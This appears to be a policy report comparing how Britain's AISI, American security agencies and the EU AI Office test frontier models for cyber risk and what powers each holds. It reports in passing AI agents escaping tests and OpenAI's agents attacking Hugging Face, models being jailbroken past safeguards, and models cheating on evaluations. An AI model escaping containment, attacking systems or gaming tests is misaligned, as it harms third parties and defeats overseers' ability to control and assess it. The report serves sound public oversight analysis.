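In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defends the arrangement by drawing on the history of factory law. Parliament passed laws to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concludes that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. A law requiring developers to make their models safe would achieve little if nobody in government could tell whether they had complied.

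The example also supports AISI's critics, because the factory inspectors had the power to enter a mill and penalise its owner. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and his argument seems to be that government should build expertise before it legislates, not that expertise makes law unnecessary.

Expertise depends on hiring, and AISI's founders designed the institute to be "like a startup in the government". Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has attracted top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. It can offer work on unreleased models and direct access to ministers, which few employers can match. But AISI might still hire well if it had regulatory powers. A regulator with flexible hiring rules and a research programme might attract many of the same people, though perhaps not those who want to avoid legal casework.

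AISI's lack of regulatory power matters more to what companies are willing to show it. A developer takes a risk when it hands over an unfinished model with its filters off. If the tester could fine the company, or pass its notes to someone who could, the company would have good reason to share less. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs who want much stronger laws, accepts that voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made AISI's work possible. However, nobody can measure what companies would have withheld from a British regulator, because Britain has never had one for frontier models.

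Tests also go out of date quickly. If Parliament had written The Last Ones and a pass mark into law in the spring of 2026, the test would have been nearly useless by winter. AISI can change its methods without asking anyone. This is a good reason to keep the details of testing out of legislation, but a law could still require companies to provide access and let the institute decide how to use it.

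### When goodwill runs out

The weakness of this arrangement is that AISI cannot compel developers to cooperate. *Guardrails for growth*, which the committee published on 18 November 2026, points out that a developer cooperating voluntarily can still withhold a new model from testers until it is on sale, fail to disclose an incident, or do nothing when the government judges a model less safe than the company does. Suppose AISI finds that a new model can take over a well-protected network and that its safeguards are easy to bypass, but the developer considers the safeguards good enough. AISI can tell the company, warn ministers and publish its results, but the company can still release the model, and ministers have no specific power to stop it.

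AISI lost access in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies go first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. Outside testers often have only two or three days with a model before its release, so a 17-day gap is long enough to miss that testing period entirely.

The episode also shows the limits of the argument from trust. Even a company that does not fear AISI, because AISI cannot fine anyone, may stop cooperating if its own government asks it to.

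Defenders of the arrangement can reply that a British law might not have helped much. Two American companies would have had a legal duty in Britain and a request from the White House, and it is not clear which they would have put first. *Guardrails for growth* itself notes that most of the strongest models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent company.

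A power to stop a model's release is also limited against cyber risk, because a criminal abroad could still use the model to attack British hospitals. Meanwhile, British customers would lose it, including those who wanted to find flaws in their own software. This is a strong argument against trying to protect Britain by banning models, but a weaker one against demanding access to them, since knowing what a model can do helps defenders prepare even if they cannot prevent its release.

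Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI rely less on early access. It could help build a British industry of private testers, a field that already supports 12,500 jobs, and set requirements for those who test AI used in critical infrastructure. Several other national institutes already use its free testing software, Inspect. AISI could also develop ways to verify what AI companies do and to trace the actions of AI agents. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI would make a good "honest broker" because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. They concede that some of this work would need a wider mandate and warn against overstretching the technical staff. These changes would make AISI more useful when companies deny it access, but they would not let the government learn what the next model can do before criminals have it.

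MPs have also asked whether the government is too close to the companies. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan, the committee chair Chi Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. AISI, which is separate from ARIA, has a similar problem because it recruits from the companies it tests and needs to stay on good terms with them. In October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced a long-term inquiry in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). At the first hearing, MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work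 with AISI.

### Many regulators and no AI bill

Britain has no AI regulator. In a country that had one, a testing institute could pass a worrying result to someone with the power to act on it. Britain's separate authorities for matters such as data protection, equality and consumer rights each deal with AI when it touches on their own field, but none is responsible for whether a frontier model is too good at hacking.

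The Labour Party promised to change this in its 2024 manifesto, which said it would introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that year made a similar commitment. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), the government has not introduced such a law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make some rules on AI safety, chiefly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used the power by mid-October. After the summer's incidents with escaped agents, the government instead announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, again expanding the state's capacity without placing new duties on companies.

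Pressure for a law grew in the autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described British law on AI as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. The committee, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill that covers the whole chain from a model's developer to the organisation that uses it. It objected that developers can pass legal liability to these organisations, which are often less able to prevent harm. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that a single AI regulator should have "the teeth to ensure enforcement".

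The human rights committee focused mainly on discrimination, privacy and faked sexual images, and credited the government with reducing some risks to national security. The regulator it proposed might therefore not take over AISI's cyber work, or have the staff to understand it. *Guardrails for growth*, two months later, dealt with frontier models more directly. It listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports and restrict or halt a model's deployment. It also called for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. On this view, AISI would keep its expertise, and elected ministers answerable to Parliament would decide which risks the country should accept.

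The government responded to the human rights committee on 20 November, two days after the MPs' report came out. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) says the response emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators.

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, mostly places duties on potential victims of cyberattacks. It would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. All of these organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A water company would have to report a serious attack carried out with an AI model, but the bill would not require the model's developer to report that its agents had escaped from a test. Ministers could add requirements later, but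 Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham set out his alternative on 30 November in evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. Days earlier, someone had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions' computer systems, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attacker had used AI tools. There is no timetable for an AI bill. When MPs asked about one, he indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislates further, according to Business Quarter.

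He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The draft has four aims:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

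A purely British law looks weak because most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China. Both countries are members of the G20, which is the reason for going there. If both accepted independent checks, AISI would be less exposed to another break like the one in September. But G20 agreements are political commitments that no court enforces, and the wording leaves open who the independent experts would be, who would choose them, and whether a developer could turn them away. A version that let companies choose their own checkers would be much easier to agree on, but it would add little to what AISI already has.

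Burnham hopes for agreement at the summit in November 2027, which is slow for this subject. If models' cyber time horizons keep growing at the pace AISI last estimated, they will be almost six times as long by then. Burnham accepted that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before the summit. The evidence he had read to the MPs also makes waiting harder to defend. AISI wrote in its letter that there is evidence that companies' use of AI to build new models is speeding up development, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). It also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

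In the meantime, the government is giving AISI more work. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries and to companies that want an independent evaluation. If other governments adopt those standards, AISI will have helped write rules for developers that it still has no power to enforce.

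## The American view: voluntary tests led by security agencies

The United States began with an institute much like Britain's. Both date from the Bletchley summit of November 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, an encyclopedia article. Joe Biden's administration put the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, an agency that develops measurement methods and writes technical standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. NIST cannot fine AI developers, so its institute, like AISI, had to ask them for access to their models.

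Developers can still refuse testing, but security agencies now lead the work on cyber risk. The main one is the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the military's networks. The institute at NIST still does the unclassified part of the work.

### What the standards body did

Anthropic and OpenAI signed research and testing agreements with the institute in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* says that the Trump administration kept these agreements when it turned the institute into CAISI, but later renegotiated them to suit its priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says that the new agreements let CAISI test models before and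 after release, and that developers may supply versions with weakened safeguards or none.

CAISI has reportedly completed more than 40 evaluations. Its published reports include some on Chinese models, such as one on DeepSeek's in September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates a model that Z.ai, a Beijing company, released in June 2026. Because GLM-5.2 is open-weight, CAISI could download it and run it on its own servers without anyone's permission. To check that the model was set up properly, CAISI's staff first reproduced two of the scores that Z.ai had published.

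They then compared it with American models, whose outer filters were off for the capability tests. One cyber test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns flags for results ranging from crashing the program to running its own commands. Criminals can do much the same with newly published patches. The other cyber test, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks.

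| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (flags earned) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (tasks solved) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

Mythos Preview is far ahead at building exploits. GPT-5.5 has a small lead at solving puzzles, but that could be due to chance. This fits Epoch AI's view that Mythos's clearest leap was in writing exploits.

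CAISI also combines results from several tests into one scale, on which an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. A model that succeeds at a task half the time would succeed about 91% of the time with 400 more points. On this scale, GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. This gap is at the short end of the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI found for open-weight models.

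The safeguard results depended on whether CAISI's requests were openly malicious. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers added a public jailbreak. But it never refused when they gave it ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose. A sensible attacker would leave out the purpose too, so the exploit tasks are probably the better guide to how the model would respond to a real attack.

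CAISI also checked Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability falls between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating programs from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI judged the Chinese model significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6 on this test. GLM-5.2 came closer to Opus 4.8 on a well-known public coding test, scoring 75.3% against 87.1%. The gap may be smaller there because models learn the answers to public tests during training, though the two tests also measure somewhat different skills.

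CAISI (2026) released this assessment on 17 July, after news reports that the administration had told it to stop publishing its findings.

### How the security agencies took the lead

The announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 set off a contest between departments. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that in late April the NSA and CAISI had access to the model, but CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks, did not. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments would use. CAISI announced its three new agreements the next day. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a *Washington Post* report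 that spy agencies and the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, disagreed about who should evaluate models.

CAISI was badly placed to win. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over temporarily. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

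President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order's review of new models is voluntary, although some accounts call it mandatory. Some also wrongly date the order to 21 May, probably because the White House had planned to hold a signing in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes how the White House invited AI executives to that signing, then abruptly called it off. *Politico* published a leaked draft on 22 May, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the signed text nearly identical to it.

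### What the order provides

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they also had to build a voluntary framework for developers willing to let the government examine such models early.

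| Body | Its part in the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Helps design the benchmark and the framework; leads in setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| NSA | Helps design both; its director decides which models are covered |
| CISA | Helps design both; advises on which models are covered; helps defenders get cyber tools |
| NIST | Advises on the design of both, on behalf of the Commerce Department |

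The order does not list NIST among those the NSA's director must consult before designating a model. It does not mention CAISI at all, even though CAISI had been testing these companies' models for the government.

A participating developer first asks the government whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the agencies access for up to 30 days, roughly ten times as long as a private tester often gets. It then works with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

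The 30 days come before a model's release to those trusted partners, not before its public release, as news stories often say. If Anthropic had followed this procedure with Mythos Preview, the agencies could have had the model for a month before Apple, Google and the other partners did. The public might get such a model much later or, as with Mythos Preview, not at all.

The order also bars using its section on frontier models to create any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objects that part of the scheme is still compulsory. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he wrote that a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot decline to be labelled, and that the NSA decides the label using a test that companies "can't see or contest".

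He is right about the label, but the order attaches no duties to it. The NSA would also struggle to test an unreleased model without its developer's help. His complaint is stronger once a model is on sale, because the agency can then test it like any other customer. A secret finding that a product is dangerous could affect how other departments treat the company, and the agencies only have to share their assessments "as appropriate".

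Much of the rest of the order is about defence. The clearinghouse is to bring together the AI industry and companies that run critical infrastructure to find flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

### What the agencies had ready by August

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the voluntary framework was finished by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official spoke only about the framework, so it is less clear whether the classified benchmark was also ready.

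The White House has kept the framework private, although the order classifies only the benchmarking process. An official said that unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August, White House staff went through the document with invited companies, who could not scan or photograph it. The public's knowledge of the framework comes from people who were briefed on these meetings.

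According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model has to be closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. The model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. The White House wanted models that were nearly ready for release, which makes sense because a result for an early version may not hold for the finished one.

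The framework leaves out open-weight models. This may help American developers compete with companies like Z.ai, but it is hard to justify on security grounds. Although the strongest models are closed and Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit their open-weight models anyway, an American company cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it, so a test after release comes too late to change what happens.

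Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that he would not say which companies were taking part or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. In September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one person summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean", and companies still did not know exactly how to approach the government or who would examine their models.

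By then the secrecy itself was in dispute. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against several agencies and criticism from the campaign group Protect Democracy. On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had still not published the framework.

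Even so, the reviews had probably begun by late September, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had examined them. If so, the agencies were testing models while some companies were still unsure of the rules.

### The Super Intelligence Force and CAISI's new name

At the end of September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. On 4 October he created a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred term for AI, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

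The Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said the force would coordinate the government's work so that America stays ahead, and did not describe it as a tester or a regulator. By choosing Clayton to lead it, he gave the intelligence agencies a leading role in AI policy as well as in testing.

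CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's official page on the center, it is still the industry's main point of contact for testing, and it leads "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also assesses foreign models and works on test methods with the intelligence agencies. A developer might therefore deal with CAISSI about one cyber test and with the NSA about another.

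Former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics fear that political appointees will soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring more attention and money to the center, which has a small budget of $10 million a year.

### The case for testing by spies

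Designers of cyber tests must decide what a realistic attack looks like. The NSA has a great advantage in judging this because it watches foreign hackers at work and breaks into foreign networks itself, so it knows which defences stop skilled intruders. AISI's ranges, by contrast, have had no human defenders. The NSA can also test models on networks closed to outsiders. Defense One cites a *New York Times* report that the agency is already using a version of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks.

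Britain accepts part of this argument, and AISI draws on the NCSC's knowledge of real attacks. Early access has support from both parties in Washington. According to Machine Brief's *White House's AI Plan*, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" to deny the intelligence agencies early access, though he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a say.

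Keeping tests secret has advantages. If a test is public, its answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well without having the skill being tested. A developer that knew the threshold could also tune a model to score just below it. Publishing a realistic test of how to break into a power company would also reveal part of how to do it.

The agencies can also act on what they learn, whereas a research institute would have to persuade other bodies to act. Suppose the NSA finds that a new model is unusually good at attacking a common type of router. With a month's notice, the clearinghouse could help the manufacturer prepare a patch, and CISA could warn the agencies that use the router, before the model reached anyone else.

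Of these arguments, the one about knowledge of real attackers most clearly favours the NSA. A test can be secret without a spy agency running it. CAISI wrote PortBench, kept the questions private and published the scores. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July NIST announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data. Classifying the whole process also makes mistakes harder to find. AISI disclosed the faulty network setting that had made Zero Energy easier than it intended. If the classified benchmark had a similar fault, very few people could notice it.

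### Expertise, company secrets and the NSA's own interests

Evaluators need to know how to bring out a model's full ability and notice when it has cheated, which are different skills from hacking. CAISI has practised them in dozens of evaluations. The NSA has used AI for decades, according to Kosiba, but outsiders cannot judge how well it evaluates the latest models. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA has lost more than a thousand staff, including many of its AI security experts, but insists that it is ready for its new role.

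The agencies could solve much of this problem by working closely with CAISI, as its remit allows. Whether they do depends partly on how long CAISI can keep good people without a permanent director.

Developers also have to trust the government with their secrets. An unreleased model may have cost a great deal to train, and a thief who copied its weights would have nearly everything needed to run it. The secure environments and access logs in the framework should help, but each agency that joins a review adds people who might leak something. The NSA has had serious leaks. In 2017 an anonymous group published EternalBlue, an exploit the agency had kept secret. North Korean hackers then used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

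A smaller AI company may worry more about its rivals. The three biggest labs commented on the draft framework, while companies that were not invited to the August meetings did not know what it contained. The government and developers will also jointly choose who gets early access to covered models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics fear officials may be "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". So far this is a suspicion, but the White House could do a lot to dispel it by publishing the rules for choosing partners.

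The most difficult problem is that the NSA also attacks foreign networks. According to the *New York Times* report, the agency is evaluating how well Mythos finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that tests a powerful new model may therefore want to use it as a weapon. If the model finds a flaw in software that both Americans and Russians use, telling the manufacturer protects the Americans but also closes a way into Russian networks. The NSA kept secret the Windows flaw behind its EternalBlue exploit, which later leaked and was used in the 2017 WannaCry attack.

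There are some checks on this. The NSA has American networks of its own to protect, and the clearinghouse gives Treasury and CISA a role in getting flaws fixed. The order also requires early access to come with "appropriate" limits on use. But the framework is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may use a model against foreign targets during the 30 days.

The agencies are also customers. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (Government Executive, 2026) reports that three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling security agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and work more closely with AI companies. An agency that urgently wants a model may be slow to recommend delaying it. But it might also test more carefully, because its own staff would suffer if the model failed. Without published results, it is hard to say which effect is stronger.

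### Who can act on a bad result

Suppose the NSA finds that an American model can take over well-defended networks, and that a simple jailbreak gets past its safeguards. The NSA can warn the developer and ask for a delay. If the developer refuses, the order gives neither the NSA nor CAISI the power to block the release. CISA can issue binding orders to civilian federal agencies, but not to AI companies. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution comes after an attack and mainly applies to users.

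No federal body regulates frontier models as the AI Office does in the EU, and Trump could not easily have created one alone. Collin Hogue-Spears, a manager at the software security company Black Duck, argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that existing national security laws offer "no obvious basis" for forcing developers to submit models. In his view, a voluntary review is the most a president can set up without Congress.

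But presidents can put pressure on a company in other ways. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in mid-June 2026 the government barred non-citizens from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that the company suspended Fable 5. Defense One describes the episode as a dispute over export controls, which are rules on what foreigners may receive. The restrictions temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, and the administration has since lifted them.

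In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop contract terms against using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group. The Center warns that both actions show companies what the administration may do if they refuse its requests.

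So the government can act on a bad test result, but only by using laws written for other purposes. This may suit a developer on good terms with the White House, but for others it could be worse than regulation, because a regulator normally has to publish its rules, give reasons and defend its decisions in court. It also makes the review less voluntary than it looks, since a company deciding whether to hand over a model will remember what happened to Anthropic.

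Some states have laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including some kinds of cyberattack, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, for example if a developer breaks its own published safety rules. But the law does not let California demand a model for testing or block a release because of a bad result. Axios reports that the state laws do not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. SB 53 probably does not cover it because the law's definition of a critical incident mostly depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm.

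## The European view: a regulator with the legal power to test

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can fine a provider that refuses to hand over a model for testing, a power that neither AISI nor the American agencies have. The Commission uses this power through the AI Office.

Much of the Act covers products that use AI, such as software that screens job applicants. EU lawmakers have postponed some of the rules on those products to 2027 and 2028, but they did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

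### What providers have to do

The strictest duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level the leading developers' models have long exceeded. Under the European Commission's guidance, a provider must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model. The regulator should therefore know that a model is being developed, but not yet how good it is at hacking.

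Article 55 of the Act requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user might, and to assess and reduce any systemic risks. The provider must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The article does not define a good evaluation. Most of the relevant providers have signed a more detailed set of commitments, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which lists cyberattacks among four risks that signatories must always assess. A provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties.

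Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the AI Office has since opened complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on other companies' models, as well as a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful for cyber risk, because a provider's employees usually know about an alarming test result before regulators do.

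### From a request to a recall

The Commission's main powers over these providers are in four articles:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it, and demand the access they need |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a provider |

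The Commission normally starts with a request for information. If a provider ignores it, the Commission can issue a second request, and it can fine a provider that ignores both, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer, which matters a great deal to a small office that has to take much of what it reads on trust.

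Article 92 gives the AI Office two grounds for testing a model. It can check whether the provider has met its duties, but only if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk without requesting information first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before it asks for access to the model, it may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards.

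Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August, the Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its hosting infrastructure and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It can ask for access to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The provider must not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the test, and the Commission can make it switch off logging of the testers' activity. Otherwise, a provider could use the logs to learn the tasks in a secret cyber test and train its next model to pass them.

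AISI gets some of this access too, but only because companies agree to give it.

If a test gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a provider that fails to comply risks a fine. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a provider can instead offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The provider of a model that is dangerously good at hacking might offer to give access only to vetted users at first. A recall would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

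Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

In an emergency the Commission can act sooner. The implementing regulation lets it temporarily keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. Both conditions must be met, but the Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks, so the Commission could argue that releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards is itself a breach.

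None of this amounts to a licence. A provider does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval before it releases a model.

### The Scientific Panel

In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of experts to support the AI Office. They serve in a personal capacity and must be independent of all providers. If they believe a model poses a systemic risk, they can send the Office a "qualified alert", which the Act specifically names as a reason to test the model. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model, without an open call for candidates.

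At the panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, members were still discussing the scope of their first work on cyber risk and other dangers, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Article 84 of the Act also requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", which would give independent technical advice and help the authorities that check products on the European market. The Commission does not appear to have designated any yet. They would probably work mostly on AI products, so the AI Office would still need other testers for frontier models.

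### Testers hired by the provider

Providers that sign the Code of Practice agree, under Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, to have a qualified independent external evaluator test their models in addition to running their own tests. A provider is exempt if its model is at least as safe as a similar model whose risks it has already assessed. It is also exempt if it has searched properly and failed to find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

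A model with much greater cyber ability than an earlier one should not qualify for the first exception, because the earlier model would no longer be a good guide to its risks. The second exception is easier to abuse, because there are few good cyber evaluators and a provider in a hurry may not search thoroughly for one.

The evaluator gives its report to the provider. Under Measure 7.4, the provider must pass any such reports to the AI Office with its Model Report, which sets out the model's risks and explains why the provider considers them acceptable. The Model Report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, so an outside tester may know about a new hacking ability days or weeks before the regulator does.

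The provider also chooses the evaluator and will often pay it, so an evaluator that hopes for more work may hesitate to embarrass its client. The AI Office is therefore developing a system for scoring evaluators on skill and independence, which it presented to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (October 2026) says that evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". A strict reading might rule out anyone the provider pays. Workshop participants suggested criteria for judging financial independence, and the Office says its views may still change.

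### Testers hired by the AI Office

The AI Office also buys testing help for itself, through a tender called *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. The tender has six lots, each a separate contract. Five are about particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks, which the tender calls "cyber offence";
- loss of control over AI;
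- harmful manipulation;
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way AI and society interact.

The sixth lot is for software, cloud computing and methods for testing AI agents.

Contractors on the five risk lots have similar tasks. They hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and how capable it would have to be. They build tests that only the Commission can use, and fit existing public tests into the same scheme. They also write a standard procedure for assessing risk and brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents. When the Office asks, they carry out more complex evaluations, such as attacks on a model's safeguards or studies of how much more people can do with a model than without it.

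For cyber risk, setting the thresholds may be harder than building the tests. AISI could publish its Zero Energy results without deciding whether the models were too dangerous. A regulator that wants to restrict a model has to make that decision, and may have to defend it in court.

On 5 November 2026, Capgemini (2026), a French consultancy, announced that it would lead the cyber lot. Its partners are Wavestone, another consultancy, and the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's public laboratory for measurement and testing. The consortium will model new cyberattack risks, develop evaluation tools, design technical methods for checking compliance, and test AI models on demand. The announcement did not include the contract's value or length.

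Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, suggests that the programme could lead to compulsory audits before highly capable models are deployed in the EU. The contract cannot impose such audits by itself, and they would probably need a change in the law because the Act does not make release depend on approval.

The lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons started earlier. In February, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, announced that it would lead this work for three years (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks from AI. The cyber consortium was announced nine months later, after Mythos Preview and three months into enforcement.

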